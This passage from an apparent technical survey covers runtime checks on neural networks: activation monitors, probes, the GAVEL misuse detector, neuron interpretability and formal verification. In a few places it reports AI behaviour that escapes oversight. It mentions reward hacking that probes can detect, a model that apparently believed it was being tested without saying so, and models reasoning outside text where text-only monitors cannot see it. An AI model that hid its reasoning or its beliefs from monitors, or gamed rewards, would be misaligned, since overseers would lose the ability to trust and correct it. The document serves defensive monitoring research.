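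Widening the box reduces false alarms but causes more misses. Suppose that each neuron's normal values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that some error shifts one neuron upward by 4. If one ordinary input in 10,000 falls above the neuron's range and one in 10,000 falls below it, the range runs from −3.72 to 3.72.

| Range of each neuron | False alarms over 512 neurons, at most | Errors that push the shifted neuron out of range |
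|---|---|---|
| ±3.72 | 10% | 61% |
| ±4.09 (10% wider) | 2.2% | 46% |
| ±4.65 (25% wider) | 0.2% | 26% |

Widening the box is worthwhile if errors move activations far, but not if they move them only slightly. In one of Henzinger and colleagues' tests, with five known and five unknown digits, widening the box by 9% was enough to remove every false alarm.

These monitors are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers kept refining them for several years. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) generalized both kinds by recording which of several intervals each neuron's value falls into. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) considered more elaborate shapes but stayed with boxes, partly because they take little memory and are quick to check. By the time of the overview *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based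 Perception* (2023), machine-learning researchers had used on/off patterns to build some of the best detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

### Comparing the layers with the answer

A monitor can also check whether a network's layers agree with its final answer. Earlier research had found that a network sometimes reaches the right answer in an inner layer and then changes it to a wrong one. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues built a tool called SelfChecker around this finding in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2021). They had reason not to rely on the network's confidence, because one of their networks gave its answer a probability above 70% for three quarters of the CIFAR-10 images it misclassified.

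For each layer and class, SelfChecker estimates how common different activations were in training by placing a small bell curve on each training example's activations and adding up the curves. For a new input, it infers a class from each layer by choosing the one whose summed curve is highest at the input's activations. If most of these classes differ from the network's answer, SelfChecker raises an alarm. In one example, the network classified a handwritten 6 as a 1, while the classes inferred from its three inner layers were 1, 6 and 6.

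Some layers' votes are not useful, so SelfChecker tests every combination of layers on a separate set of labeled images and keeps the best one for each class. A second vote can then cancel an alarm or add one.

Xiao and colleagues tested SelfChecker on ten combinations of network and image dataset. It caught 42% to 84% of the wrong answers (61% on average) and raised false alarms on 0.2% to 7.1% of the right ones (2% on average). Both rates were highest on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 kinds of object, where the networks were wrong about a third of the time.

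They also adapted the method to two networks that steer cars, where it detected 99% and 93% of the abnormal cases, with false-alarm rates of 9.4% and 4.6%. But abnormal cases were so rare that only about 33% and 23% of the alarms were real, judging by the paper's combined scores.

Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues reran SelfChecker on its original CIFAR-10 network in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024) and got nearly the same result as its developers. In their rerun, SelfChecker caught 64% of the network's wrong answers and raised false alarms on 3% of its right ones. They couldn't run the original code on tables of bank, credit, housing and medical data because the density calculation failed.

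Because SelfChecker looks for disagreement between the network's inner layers and its final prediction, it can catch a mistake on an ordinary input if the inner layers indicate the right class. But it can miss unfamiliar inputs, because it picks the most similar class for each layer even when none is similar. An image of something absent from the training data will therefore pass if the layers' classes happen to agree.

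### Rules that a verifier can prove

Daikon's likely invariants became much more trustworthy once a verifier had proved them. Prophecy, a tool from researchers at NASA Ames and Carnegie Mellon, aims to learn and prove similar rules for neural networks. The idea dates from 2019, and *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes the current version. The user chooses a postcondition, such as "the network correctly answers 5". The tool records the activations of a layer's neurons for many inputs and fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about single neurons. Each path through the tree that leads to a single outcome becomes a rule, and the path's conditions on the neurons form the rule's precondition. Prophecy can then pass the rule to Marabou, a program that tries to prove statements about networks.

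One rule for the digit 5 held for 4,332 training images. On new images, it was never wrong and covered 78% of the cases it was meant to. Marabou proved in 15 seconds that the network outputs 5 whenever the rule's conditions hold and the values stay within the range seen in training.

The rule concerns the network's last layer, whose ten neurons apparently give the final scores for the ten digits. It requires the score for 5 to be above about 2,203 and the scores for all the other digits except 9 to be below that, so the proof that the network answers 5 is unsurprising. A rule for the digit 2, based on whether 15 of the 32 neurons in the previous layer were on or off, was harder to prove. Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits and ran out of time on the remaining three, and the whole process took 20 minutes. On new images, this rule covered only 18% of its cases.

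Even a complete proof would establish only what the network will output, not whether the image really shows a 5. Daikon's users have an advantage because an invariant such as "the index never exceeds the end of the array" is itself a property they want the program to have.

Prophecy can also learn rules that predict whether an answer is right or wrong, which is closer to what an operator needs. Pinconschi and colleagues report that, on the CIFAR-10 network, Prophecy caught 4.9% of wrong answers, with false alarms on 2.3% of right ones. The network had made few mistakes on its training images, so Prophecy had few wrong answers to learn from. When the training data had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the reported detection rate rose to 74% and the false alarm rate to 18%.

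These figures seem to contain an error. The network got 1,955 test images wrong, but the published counts imply 1,860 wrong answers in one run and 2,043 in the other. Both runs add up correctly if the columns for correct and false alarms were swapped. In that case, Prophecy caught 9.5% of wrong answers with 1.1% false alarms before balancing, and 73% with 19% false alarms after.

The same swap matters more for DeepInfer, a tool by Ahmed, Gao and Rajan that works backward from the network's output to preconditions on its input, as one can for a program. Pinconschi and colleagues, who had to modify it to run on images, report that it caught 89% of wrong answers with 27% false alarms. With the columns swapped, it caught 76% and flagged 49% of the right answers. They rated DeepInfer the best of the three tools on average, but that ranking may not hold after a correction.

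Larger networks bring back the problem of coincidence. Gopinath and colleagues applied Prophecy to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and looked for rules that separate its right answers from its wrong ones on pictures of cars and trucks. They had 263,168 activations per image but only 497 images, and used about 350 of those to learn the rules. With so many neurons, some will neatly separate a few hundred images by luck.

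The best rule for wrong answers was always right on the images it was learned from. On new images, 36% of the answers it flagged were wrong, and it caught 8% of the wrong answers. About 33% of the answers in that test set were wrong, so flagging images at random would have done nearly as well. The rule for right answers was correct 67% of the time, which is also the share of right answers in the set. Daikon's chance test is meant to remove conditions like these, though a version for networks would have to account for the enormous number of candidate conditions.

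### Unfamiliar answers and wrong answers

*Data Sanity Check for Deep Learning Systems via Learnt Assertions* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes SaneDL, a tool with some of the highest detection rates. Its assertions are autoencoders, small networks that learn to compress a layer's activations and then restore them. An autoencoder is usually bad at restoring activations unlike those it was trained on, so SaneDL rejects an input if the restoration error exceeds a set multiple (typically 2 to 4) of the average error in training.

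When Lu and colleagues gave handwritten digits to networks that classify clothing, SaneDL caught more than 99% of the digits and rejected about 2% of the clothes. When they mixed company logos in with traffic signs, it caught 93 to 95% of the logos and rejected 8 to 10% of the signs.

SelfChecker's rates are worse than these, but it had a different task, which was to detect mistakes on ordinary inputs. Any label a clothing classifier gives a handwritten digit is wrong. Such experiments, and those of Henzinger and colleagues, are designed so that the monitor should reject every unfamiliar input. They show that monitors can recognize foreign inputs, but provide little evidence about whether monitors can detect mistakes on ordinary ones.

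In the digit experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 89% of the warnings under exact matching were such mistakes, raised on images that the network had read correctly. This is to be expected of a useful network, because people train it to handle inputs it hasn't seen before. A new pattern with a right answer is a sign that the network has learned something general. The null on Daikon's stack was likewise a legitimate value that the tests had happened to leave out.

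Conversely, in 31% of the network's mistakes, the activation pattern was already stored for the class the network had wrongly chosen. A carelessly written 4 can look so much like a 9 that the network's later layers represent it as they would a real 9. The information that would expose the mistake is lost before the monitored layer, so changing the distance or box width cannot recover it. Mistakes that a network has learned from its training data are even harder to detect, because its activations will look familiar every time it repeats them.

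Cheng and colleagues could leave misclassified training images out of the stored patterns because every image had a label. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, notes that labels are often unavailable for live traffic, so operators track changes in the inputs and predictions instead. They can also track unfamiliar activations. A rising number of these may mean that conditions have changed and the network needs updating, even if most of its answers are right.

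To detect mistakes rather than novelty, a monitor generally needs examples of mistakes to learn from. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) uses a second trained network to predict failures from the first network's activations, which takes 15 milliseconds per image. Much of the recent work on language models reviewed in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) looks for particular behaviors, such as refusals or attempts to game a reward, often with probes, which are small classifiers trained on labeled activations.

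## Can a check refer to a concept the network has learned?

A programmer can assert that an account balance is never negative because the program has a variable for the balance. A language model has no variable for "this email is a scam", but if scams produce different activations from other emails, a programmer can use the difference to compute a substitute. The usual way is to train a linear probe, as Google DeepMind has done for its Gemini models.

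### A variable made from labeled examples

The programmer collects texts in which the concept is present and texts in which it is absent, runs them through the network, and records the activations at one layer. Each text then has a vector of activations, h, and a label, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. The probe consists of one weight for each activation, collected in a vector w, and a constant b. Its score is

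p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Real layers have thousands of activations, but three are enough to show the calculation. With h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.2, 0.4, −2) and b = −0.5,

w · h + b = 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

and p is 0.62. A check with a threshold of 0.5 would raise an alarm, and one with a threshold of 0.9 would not.

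Training adjusts the weights one example at a time. If y is the label, the program adds η(y − p)h to w and η(y − p) to b, where η is a small step size. If the example above has the label 1 and η is 0.1, one step raises the score for the same activations from 0.62 to 0.68. With the label 0, the score would fall to 0.53. A simpler method skips the fitting and sets w to the average activations of the positive examples minus those of the negative ones.

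Testing whether p exceeds 0.9 is as exact as testing whether a balance is negative, but the meaning of p is uncertain. Code defines the balance, and a programmer can read every line that changes it, whereas only the labels define the probe's concept. If the people who labeled the emails counted pushy advertisements as scams, the probe will learn to flag pushy advertisements, and the error will not show up in the arithmetic.

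### Rules over activations

In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) make perhaps the fullest attempt to write assertions about a network's concepts. They modeled their rules on those that computer security defenders share for recognizing attacks. They argue that a detector trained on a broad category such as hate speech learns too much, and may flag harmless conversations about ethnic cultures. GAVEL instead detects 23 narrower concepts, called cognitive elements, and combines them with "and", "or" and "not". The elements include instructions to the user (such as to click something or send money), things the model does (such as creating content or making threats) and topics (such as taxation and personal information).

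GPT-4.1 wrote the training texts, about 300 for each element. Recording the monitored model's activations as it read these texts gave weak results, so the researchers told the model to think about the element, by name, while revising each text, and recorded the activations as it wrote the revision. This made the detector more accurate, but nobody tells the model to think about threats in actual use, so the training activations come from a situation that doesn't occur there.

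The detector is a small neural network, more flexible than a linear probe. For each token it outputs 23 separate probabilities, which needn't add up to one because a sentence can threaten the reader and mention taxes at once. But the training labels mark only one element per text, so a text written for "payment tools" counts as a negative example of "send" even if it also tells the reader to send money. Even so, the detector found several elements on the same token in 54% of the malicious conversations it caught.

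GAVEL then looks back over a window of tokens, which in the experiments was usually the whole conversation. An element counts as present if its probability passed a threshold anywhere in the window. The phishing rule tells the model to refuse if it is creating content and any of three other elements is present. Suppose a user asks for an email from a bank that urges customers to click a link. With made-up probabilities and a threshold of 0.5 for every element, the check might go like this:

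| Element | Highest probability after "Dear customer" | Highest probability after "click the link below" |
|---|---|---|
| Create content | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Click | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| Provide | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Personal information | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Rule satisfied? | No | Yes |

At the second point, the rule reads "true and (true or false or false)", which is true.

The published rule contains a mistake. Its readable version lists "grant" (asking for permissions or access), but its formula uses the number for "provide" (asking for information). An email that asks a victim to approve access to an account could satisfy one version and not the other. Anyone can at least find this mistake by reading the rule, which would be impossible if the rule were a list of learned weights.

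The rule also cannot require that the instruction to click be part of the content. If a user asks for a birthday poem and later for help with a printer, and the model answers "click Settings", the conversation satisfies both parts of the rule.

### How well GAVEL worked

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse on Mistral-7B, a small open model. For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 conversations containing the misuse and 500 harmless ones on related subjects, and GPT-5 checked them. The researchers set aside 50 of the misuse conversations to choose thresholds. They also gave GPT-4, now an old model, the definitions behind the rules and had it judge the conversations from the text alone.

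| Misuse | GAVEL: caught | GAVEL: false alarms | GPT-4: caught | GPT-4: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 95% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| Database attacks | 89% | 0% | 99% | 9% |
| Encouraging delusions | 90% | 1% | 90% | 0% |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | 100% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Election propaganda | 99% | 1% | 85% | 30% |
| Racism | 99% | 2% | 97% | 5% |
| Tax scams | 86% | 0% | 96% | 2% |
| Romance scams | 100% | 1% | 95% | 0% |
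| Online-shopping scams | 90% | 4% | 87% | 2% |

GAVEL's rule for election propaganda requires only that the model is creating content and that the topic is electoral politics, so a neutral article about an election should satisfy it too. In the table's row for this rule, GAVEL raised false alarms on 1% of the harmless conversations, while GPT-4 raised them on 30% when it had the definitions and on none when it didn't. If GPT-4 was applying the rule as written, this suggests that GAVEL's detector responds to something narrower than the names "create content" and "electoral politics". That would reduce false alarms, but it would also mean that people can't tell exactly what a rule covers by reading it.

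The main weakness of the test is that the same model wrote the training texts and the test conversations. On phishing examples from another research group, GAVEL caught 76%. An automated tool had written the elements and rules for that test, so the drop may be due to the rules rather than the detector. GAVEL also raised false alarms on 8.8% of ordinary conversations from the public UltraChat collection, but only 0.8% of those from a second collection. The whole-conversation window may contribute to the false alarms, because a long conversation gives unrelated elements more chances to appear. Small differences between the rates mean little, because the paper's own tables variously list the false alarm rate for online-shopping scams as 0%, 4% and 14%.

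Even if GPT-4 can do about as well by reading the text, Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that activations are worth reading because text is easier to disguise. When they padded the conversations with harmless chatter, GPT-4 caught only 55% of the phishing, while GAVEL caught 97%. But GAVEL's window guarantees some of this resilience, because an element stays present however much chatter follows it. A judge that read the text in short pieces might have a similar advantage.

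A better reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and monitors that read only text can't catch reasoning that isn't written. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in text, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

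### When a score means what its label says

For a probe to detect a concept, the network has to represent it. High accuracy on the training examples is poor evidence of this, since a probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred examples by luck, much as Prophecy's rules for CLIP did. Testing on new examples removes most of that problem. It also helps to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. The copy has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on which words the text contains, so a probe may recognize a scam from the word "password". If this probe does nearly as well as the original, the original's accuracy is weak evidence that the network learned the concept.

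A probe may fail because it was trained on the wrong activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues compared detectors trained on two kinds of activation from the same layers of Mistral-7B. The detector trained on values from inside the feedforward blocks (the parts of a language model that process each token separately) caught 31% of the racist conversations, while the one trained on attention outputs caught all of them. Someone who had tried only the first might have concluded that the model barely represents the relevant concepts.

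The probe must also read the concept itself and not something that tends to accompany it. Suppose that scams shift a network's activations by one unit in some direction, and that any mention of a bank shifts them by two units in a perpendicular direction. In the training set, 90% of the scams mention a bank, but only 10% of the harmless emails do. The difference between the averages is then one unit in the scam direction and 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6 units in the bank direction. Using this difference as w gives the following scores:

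| Email | w · h |
|---|---|
| Scam that mentions a bank | 1 + 1.6 × 2 = 4.2 |
| Harmless email that mentions a bank | 1.6 × 2 = 3.2 |
| Scam that doesn't | 1 |
| Harmless email that doesn't | 0 |

The scams average 3.88 and the harmless emails 0.32, so the halfway threshold is 2.1. This probe classifies 90% of the emails correctly and will be equally accurate on new emails from the same source, but it detects only banks. A probe fitted step by step can do better if the training set has enough exceptions for it to learn from.

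Testing on harmless emails about banks would expose the mistake. Rozenfeld and colleagues ran a similar test on a classifier they had trained on whole categories of misuse instead of separate elements. The classifier caught nearly all the phishing, but raised false alarms on 35% of the harmless conversations on related subjects. On UltraChat's ordinary conversations, its false alarm rate was only 3%, lower than GAVEL's, so testing on those alone would have made it look like the better detector.

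Testing in other languages also rules out some correlates. GAVEL's training texts were in English, yet it caught 95% of phishing conversations in Spanish and 86% in Mandarin, with false alarm rates of 2% and 1%. It can't simply be recognizing English keywords, although it might still be detecting a correlate that survives translation, such as the topic of banking.

A probe may read the right concept from information that the rest of the network ignores. Researchers test for this by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes accordingly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found small sets of neurons that encode particular steps in a model's reasoning, and showed that changing these neurons' activations could change the model's answer.

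An experiment at Anthropic had more mixed results. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to grab it. A tool that translates activations into text suggested that, by the end of this line, the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the translation, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activations. They then took the difference, Δ, and added it to the model's activations at that point:

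h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, so α sets the size of the change relative to the original activations. When α was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". But the intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were strange. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or matter more at another layer. A failed intervention therefore doesn't show that the network makes no use of what the probe detects. A successful one isn't conclusive either, because a large enough push can put a network into a state it would never reach on its own.

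How much this matters depends on what the check is for. A phishing alarm can rely on a by-product that the network never uses, as long as that by-product reliably accompanies phishing. A claim about what a model knows or intends needs more evidence than that correlation. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Probes can use such a signal to raise an alarm whether or not "know" is the right word.

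### Neurons, directions or sparse features

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of activations, and w · h measures how far the activations extend along it. Some researchers prefer to use variables the network already has, and the simplest of these is a single neuron. A check on one neuron is a probe in which all the other weights are zero, so a probe fitted to the whole layer can always do at least as well on its training examples. But a check on a neuron needs no labels or fitting, so it can't overfit to a training set.

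For years, most researchers thought neurons were too muddled for a check to use them to refer to concepts. Anthropic (2023) pointed out that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

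Sparse autoencoders are meant to untangle such mixtures. They approximate each activation vector as a weighted sum of entries from a large learned dictionary,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where the d's are fixed vectors and nearly all of the f's are zero for any one input. Each f, called a sparse feature, is then a candidate variable. Somebody still has to work out what it means, usually by looking at the texts that produce its highest values. Training the dictionary is expensive, and as Rozenfeld and colleagues note, it may not contain the concept a rule needs. Common summary scores can also fail to show whether the features reflect anything the network has learned, which is another reason to compare them with a random network.

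In 2026 many researchers returned to neurons. Arora and colleagues found that the neurons in a language model's feedforward blocks are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. For example, the neuron for cats and cars was apparently responding to a V shape that both have. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and about another 7% have two related jobs.

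An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models may explain most of the difference, but the definitions matter too. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job. In one of the essay's examples, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". These are related and may well count as one job, but a check that used this neuron to detect home improvement might raise an alarm at unrelated words containing "iy".

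*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. But two unrelated inputs can still lead to the same contribution. One neuron promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Although the neuron's output is consistent, a check for hacking that relied on it would also flag text about the Gospel's author.

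The most relevant result for checking comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), which uses neurons to detect harmful text. The chosen neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

Cammarata's colleagues then tested some of the essay's claims on a newer Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialized feedforward blocks at each step, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Another model, given a written description of a neuron, could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, which is much easier to tell apart than harmless text on a related subject. A check also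 has to work in the opposite direction, inferring the concept from the neuron's activity. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really have several unrelated roles.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply that measured 23 open models, found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Other critics reject the larger claim. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the best models is still not understood.

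The outcome of this argument matters little for writing checks. A trained classifier is usually the better detector when labeled examples are available. Without them, neurons are a reasonable place to start. Even if every neuron in a network were easy to understand, there might be no single neuron for the condition an operator cares about.

### Readings in plain language

A probe can detect only concepts that someone has thought to label. The natural-language autoencoder, the tool behind the rabbit experiment, doesn't have this limitation. It consists of two language models, both derived from the one under study. The first turns an activation vector into a few paragraphs of text, and the second predicts the vector from that text alone. Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original and predicted vectors. This requires no labels for what the activations mean, although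 the two models first train on summaries that another model wrote.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a score of 0.6 to 0.8 for the recovered vectors, on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average vector and 1 means perfect recovery. The text therefore leaves out a good deal, but it can still point to things that nobody was looking for. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the readings suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in other languages. The readings also suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They suggested this more often in test conversations than in real ones, as one would expect if they were tracking that belief.

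But the readings also contain false statements. For example, if a text mentions a royal dynasty, the reading may name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs across several neighboring tokens is more likely to be true. Training does not penalize a false statement as long as the second model can recover the vector from it.

To turn such a reading into an assertion, someone would have to decide which words count as a violation. The researchers did something similar when they searched the readings for mentions of foreign languages. But the first model chooses its words partly at random, so the same activation can produce different readings, and only some of them might trigger the alarm. For beliefs such as "this is a test", nobody has an independent record of what the model believed, so nobody can measure error rates directly.

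For now, these readings are closer to Daikon's suggestions than to assertions. When the same theme keeps appearing in them, an engineer can collect examples of it, train a probe on those examples, and test it on harmless conversations that resemble the harmful ones.

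## What do a passed check and a failed check show?

A deployed probe either flags or passes each exchange. How much either result shows depends partly on the probe's error rates. It also depends on the property the operator cares about, because a single run can't settle some properties, however good the check is.

### What a monitor can learn from one run

In runtime verification, a monitor checks a running system's sequence of states against a specification. The field distinguishes safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property, such as "the program sends no message after it has read a file", forbids a "bad thing" that happens within finitely many steps and can't be undone later. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file, and once the program has done so, any attempt to send a message is a violation. A liveness property, such as "every request eventually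 gets a response", requires a "good thing" that always remains possible. The monitor can't prove a violation by waiting, however long it waits, because the response may still come at the next step.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that a monitor that watches one run and can only halt it can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has no information about other runs, so its rule must judge each run by itself. It has no information about later steps either, and the run might end at any point, so it must reject every run with a forbidden beginning, even one that would later recover. Since it can reject a run only by halting it after finitely many steps, every forbidden run must have a forbidden beginning. A property that meets these three conditions is a safety property. Some safety properties still can't be enforced this way, because the monitor may be unable to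 prevent the forbidden step. Monitors that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce some properties that aren't safety properties.

A deadline turns many liveness properties into safety properties. "The model eventually answers the question" is a liveness property, but if the operator cuts off every response at 2,000 tokens, a response that reaches the limit without an answer is a definite violation.

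A related term is monitorability. A property is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, the run could still continue in a way that allows a definite verdict. "The program eventually closes the file" is a liveness property, yet it is monitorable, because a monitor can report success as soon as the file closes. "Every request eventually gets a response" is not, because a late response is always possible and so is another request. (OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* uses the word differently, for how well a model's written reasoning reveals misbehavior.)

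Avoiding harmful output can be a safety property too. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) assumes that once a model has produced harmful text, the response stays harmful whatever follows. That assumption is reasonable for instructions to build a weapon, but less so for a scam email that turns out to be an example in a lesson on spotting scams.

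Most internal checks have the form of a safety property, such as "the probe's score never exceeds 0.9". If an exchange ends without an alarm, the score stayed within the limit wherever the program computed it, but the program may not have computed it at every point. *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework* describes an early runtime verification tool whose specifications apply at every instant, so the code that records the program's state must not miss any change to a monitored variable. A probe that reads only the last token of a response does not check the score at any earlier token.

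### Properties that involve several runs

Suppose one program unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, and another always outputs the secret bit. The first is safe in the sense that its possible outputs don't depend on the secret, while the second leaks it. If the secret is 1 and the output is 1, the run could have come from either program. Every run of the leaky program is also a possible run of the safe one, so no check on single runs can reject the leaky program without sometimes rejecting the safe one.

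This example comes from *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009), which introduced the term "hyperproperty" for requirements of this kind. Let T be the set of a system's possible runs. An ordinary property is a set P of permitted runs, and the system satisfies it if every run in T is permitted (T ⊆ P). A hyperproperty is a set H of permitted *sets* of runs, and the system satisfies it if T is one of those sets (T ∈ H). Whether one run is acceptable can therefore depend on what the system does in other runs.

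Robustness to small changes is a hyperproperty. If D(x) is a classifier's answer to the input x, robustness requires that

distance(x, x′) ≤ ε ⟹ D(x) = D(x′)

for all pairs of inputs, where ε is the largest difference that still counts as small. If x and x′ describe two people, the same formula says that the network must treat similar people alike, a requirement known as individual fairness. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) expresses both robustness and a form of fairness in this way.

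One forward pass (a single run of the network on a single input) cannot show whether either requirement is met. Suppose a network rejects a woman's loan application. Whether it discriminated depends on what it would have done with the same application from a man, which her forward pass does not show. Her activations may contain a strong signal for her sex, but this shows only that the information was available, not that it affected the decision. Finkbeiner (2025) points out in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* that robustness requires analyzing how several executions relate.

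When two runs are enough to show a violation, a programmer can run two copies of the system side by side and treat the pair as one run. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) does this with neural networks. Its doubled network runs two applicants' data through identical, unconnected copies and outputs the absolute difference between the two decisions. An output of 1 means that the decisions differ. An operator could do the same in deployment by changing the sex recorded on each application and running the network again. This would double the computation, and each check would cover only that pair of applications.

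Another option, which takes less computation, is to compare decisions the network has already made. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents Clemont, a monitor that stores every past decision. For each new decision, Clemont looks for similar earlier inputs that got a different answer. It needs no access to the network's internals, and it worked for an image classifier with more than 350 million parameters, taking from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision.

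If Clemont finds such a pair, the network is not robust. If it finds none, the network may still not be robust, because a pair that would reveal the problem may never have arrived. A violation doesn't show which of the two decisions was wrong, so Gupta and colleagues suggest sending the pairs to human experts. They found violations in nearly all their tests, including in networks trained to be robust, though those networks had fewer. But they had deliberately corrupted some of the images, so the results don't show how common violations are among ordinary inputs.

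They also argue that robustness over all possible inputs is too strict a standard for many classifiers. If a network approves some loans and rejects others, and income can vary continuously, there may be a point at which one more dollar changes the decision. Two applicants on either side of that point can be arbitrarily similar and still get different decisions, but this matters in practice only if such pairs occur.

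### Proof for a whole set of inputs

Offline verification can answer questions that no number of passed checks can answer. Before deployment, a verifier tries to prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a set, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel. The basic method is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers.

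An example in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) shows how computing ranges layer by layer can fail to prove a true property. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. Suppose we want to prove that z is never above 3. Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so adding their ranges gives −4 ≤ z ≤ 4, which is too wide to prove it. The true range of z is −2 to 2, because x₂ cancels out, but the method misses this because it doesn't track that y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs.

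The verifier can now split the problem in half. If x₂ is between 0 and 1, then y₁ lies between −1 and 2 and y₂ between −2 and 1, so z is at most 3. The other half gives the same limit, which completes the proof. Real verifiers use tighter bounds, but they also split hard cases, and the number of pieces can double with each split. For networks built from ReLUs, verification is NP-complete in general, and methods that always reach an answer take exponential time in the worst case.

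*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the networks used in that year's competition. The largest, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. But parameter counts can be misleading, since some of the VGG-16 problems change only a single pixel, and another network with up to 67 million parameters has just two inputs. The two networks in the vision transformer benchmark have fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The benchmark's designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

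These are the sizes of the networks that research groups and companies proposed as benchmarks, and the tools may not have been able to complete proofs for networks that large. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a complete proof for a problem on an image classifier that, by the competition's figures, has about 3.8 million parameters. Memory was the main obstacle to going further.

A verifier may also contain bugs. One of the competition's benchmarks therefore consists entirely of false claims with well-hidden counterexamples, so any reported proof is probably wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one.

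Mistral-7B, the small language model that GAVEL monitored, has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as that image classifier. Nazeri and colleagues write that existing verification methods are not readily applicable to language models, because the inputs and outputs are so large and the models choose their words partly at random. They settle for bounds on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one particular prompt. If n sampled answers are all harmless, then with 99% confidence this probability is at most

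1 − 0.005^(1/n).

After 1,000 harmless answers, the limit is 0.53%. Getting it below 1 in 10,000 takes about 53,000 harmless answers, all to the same prompt.

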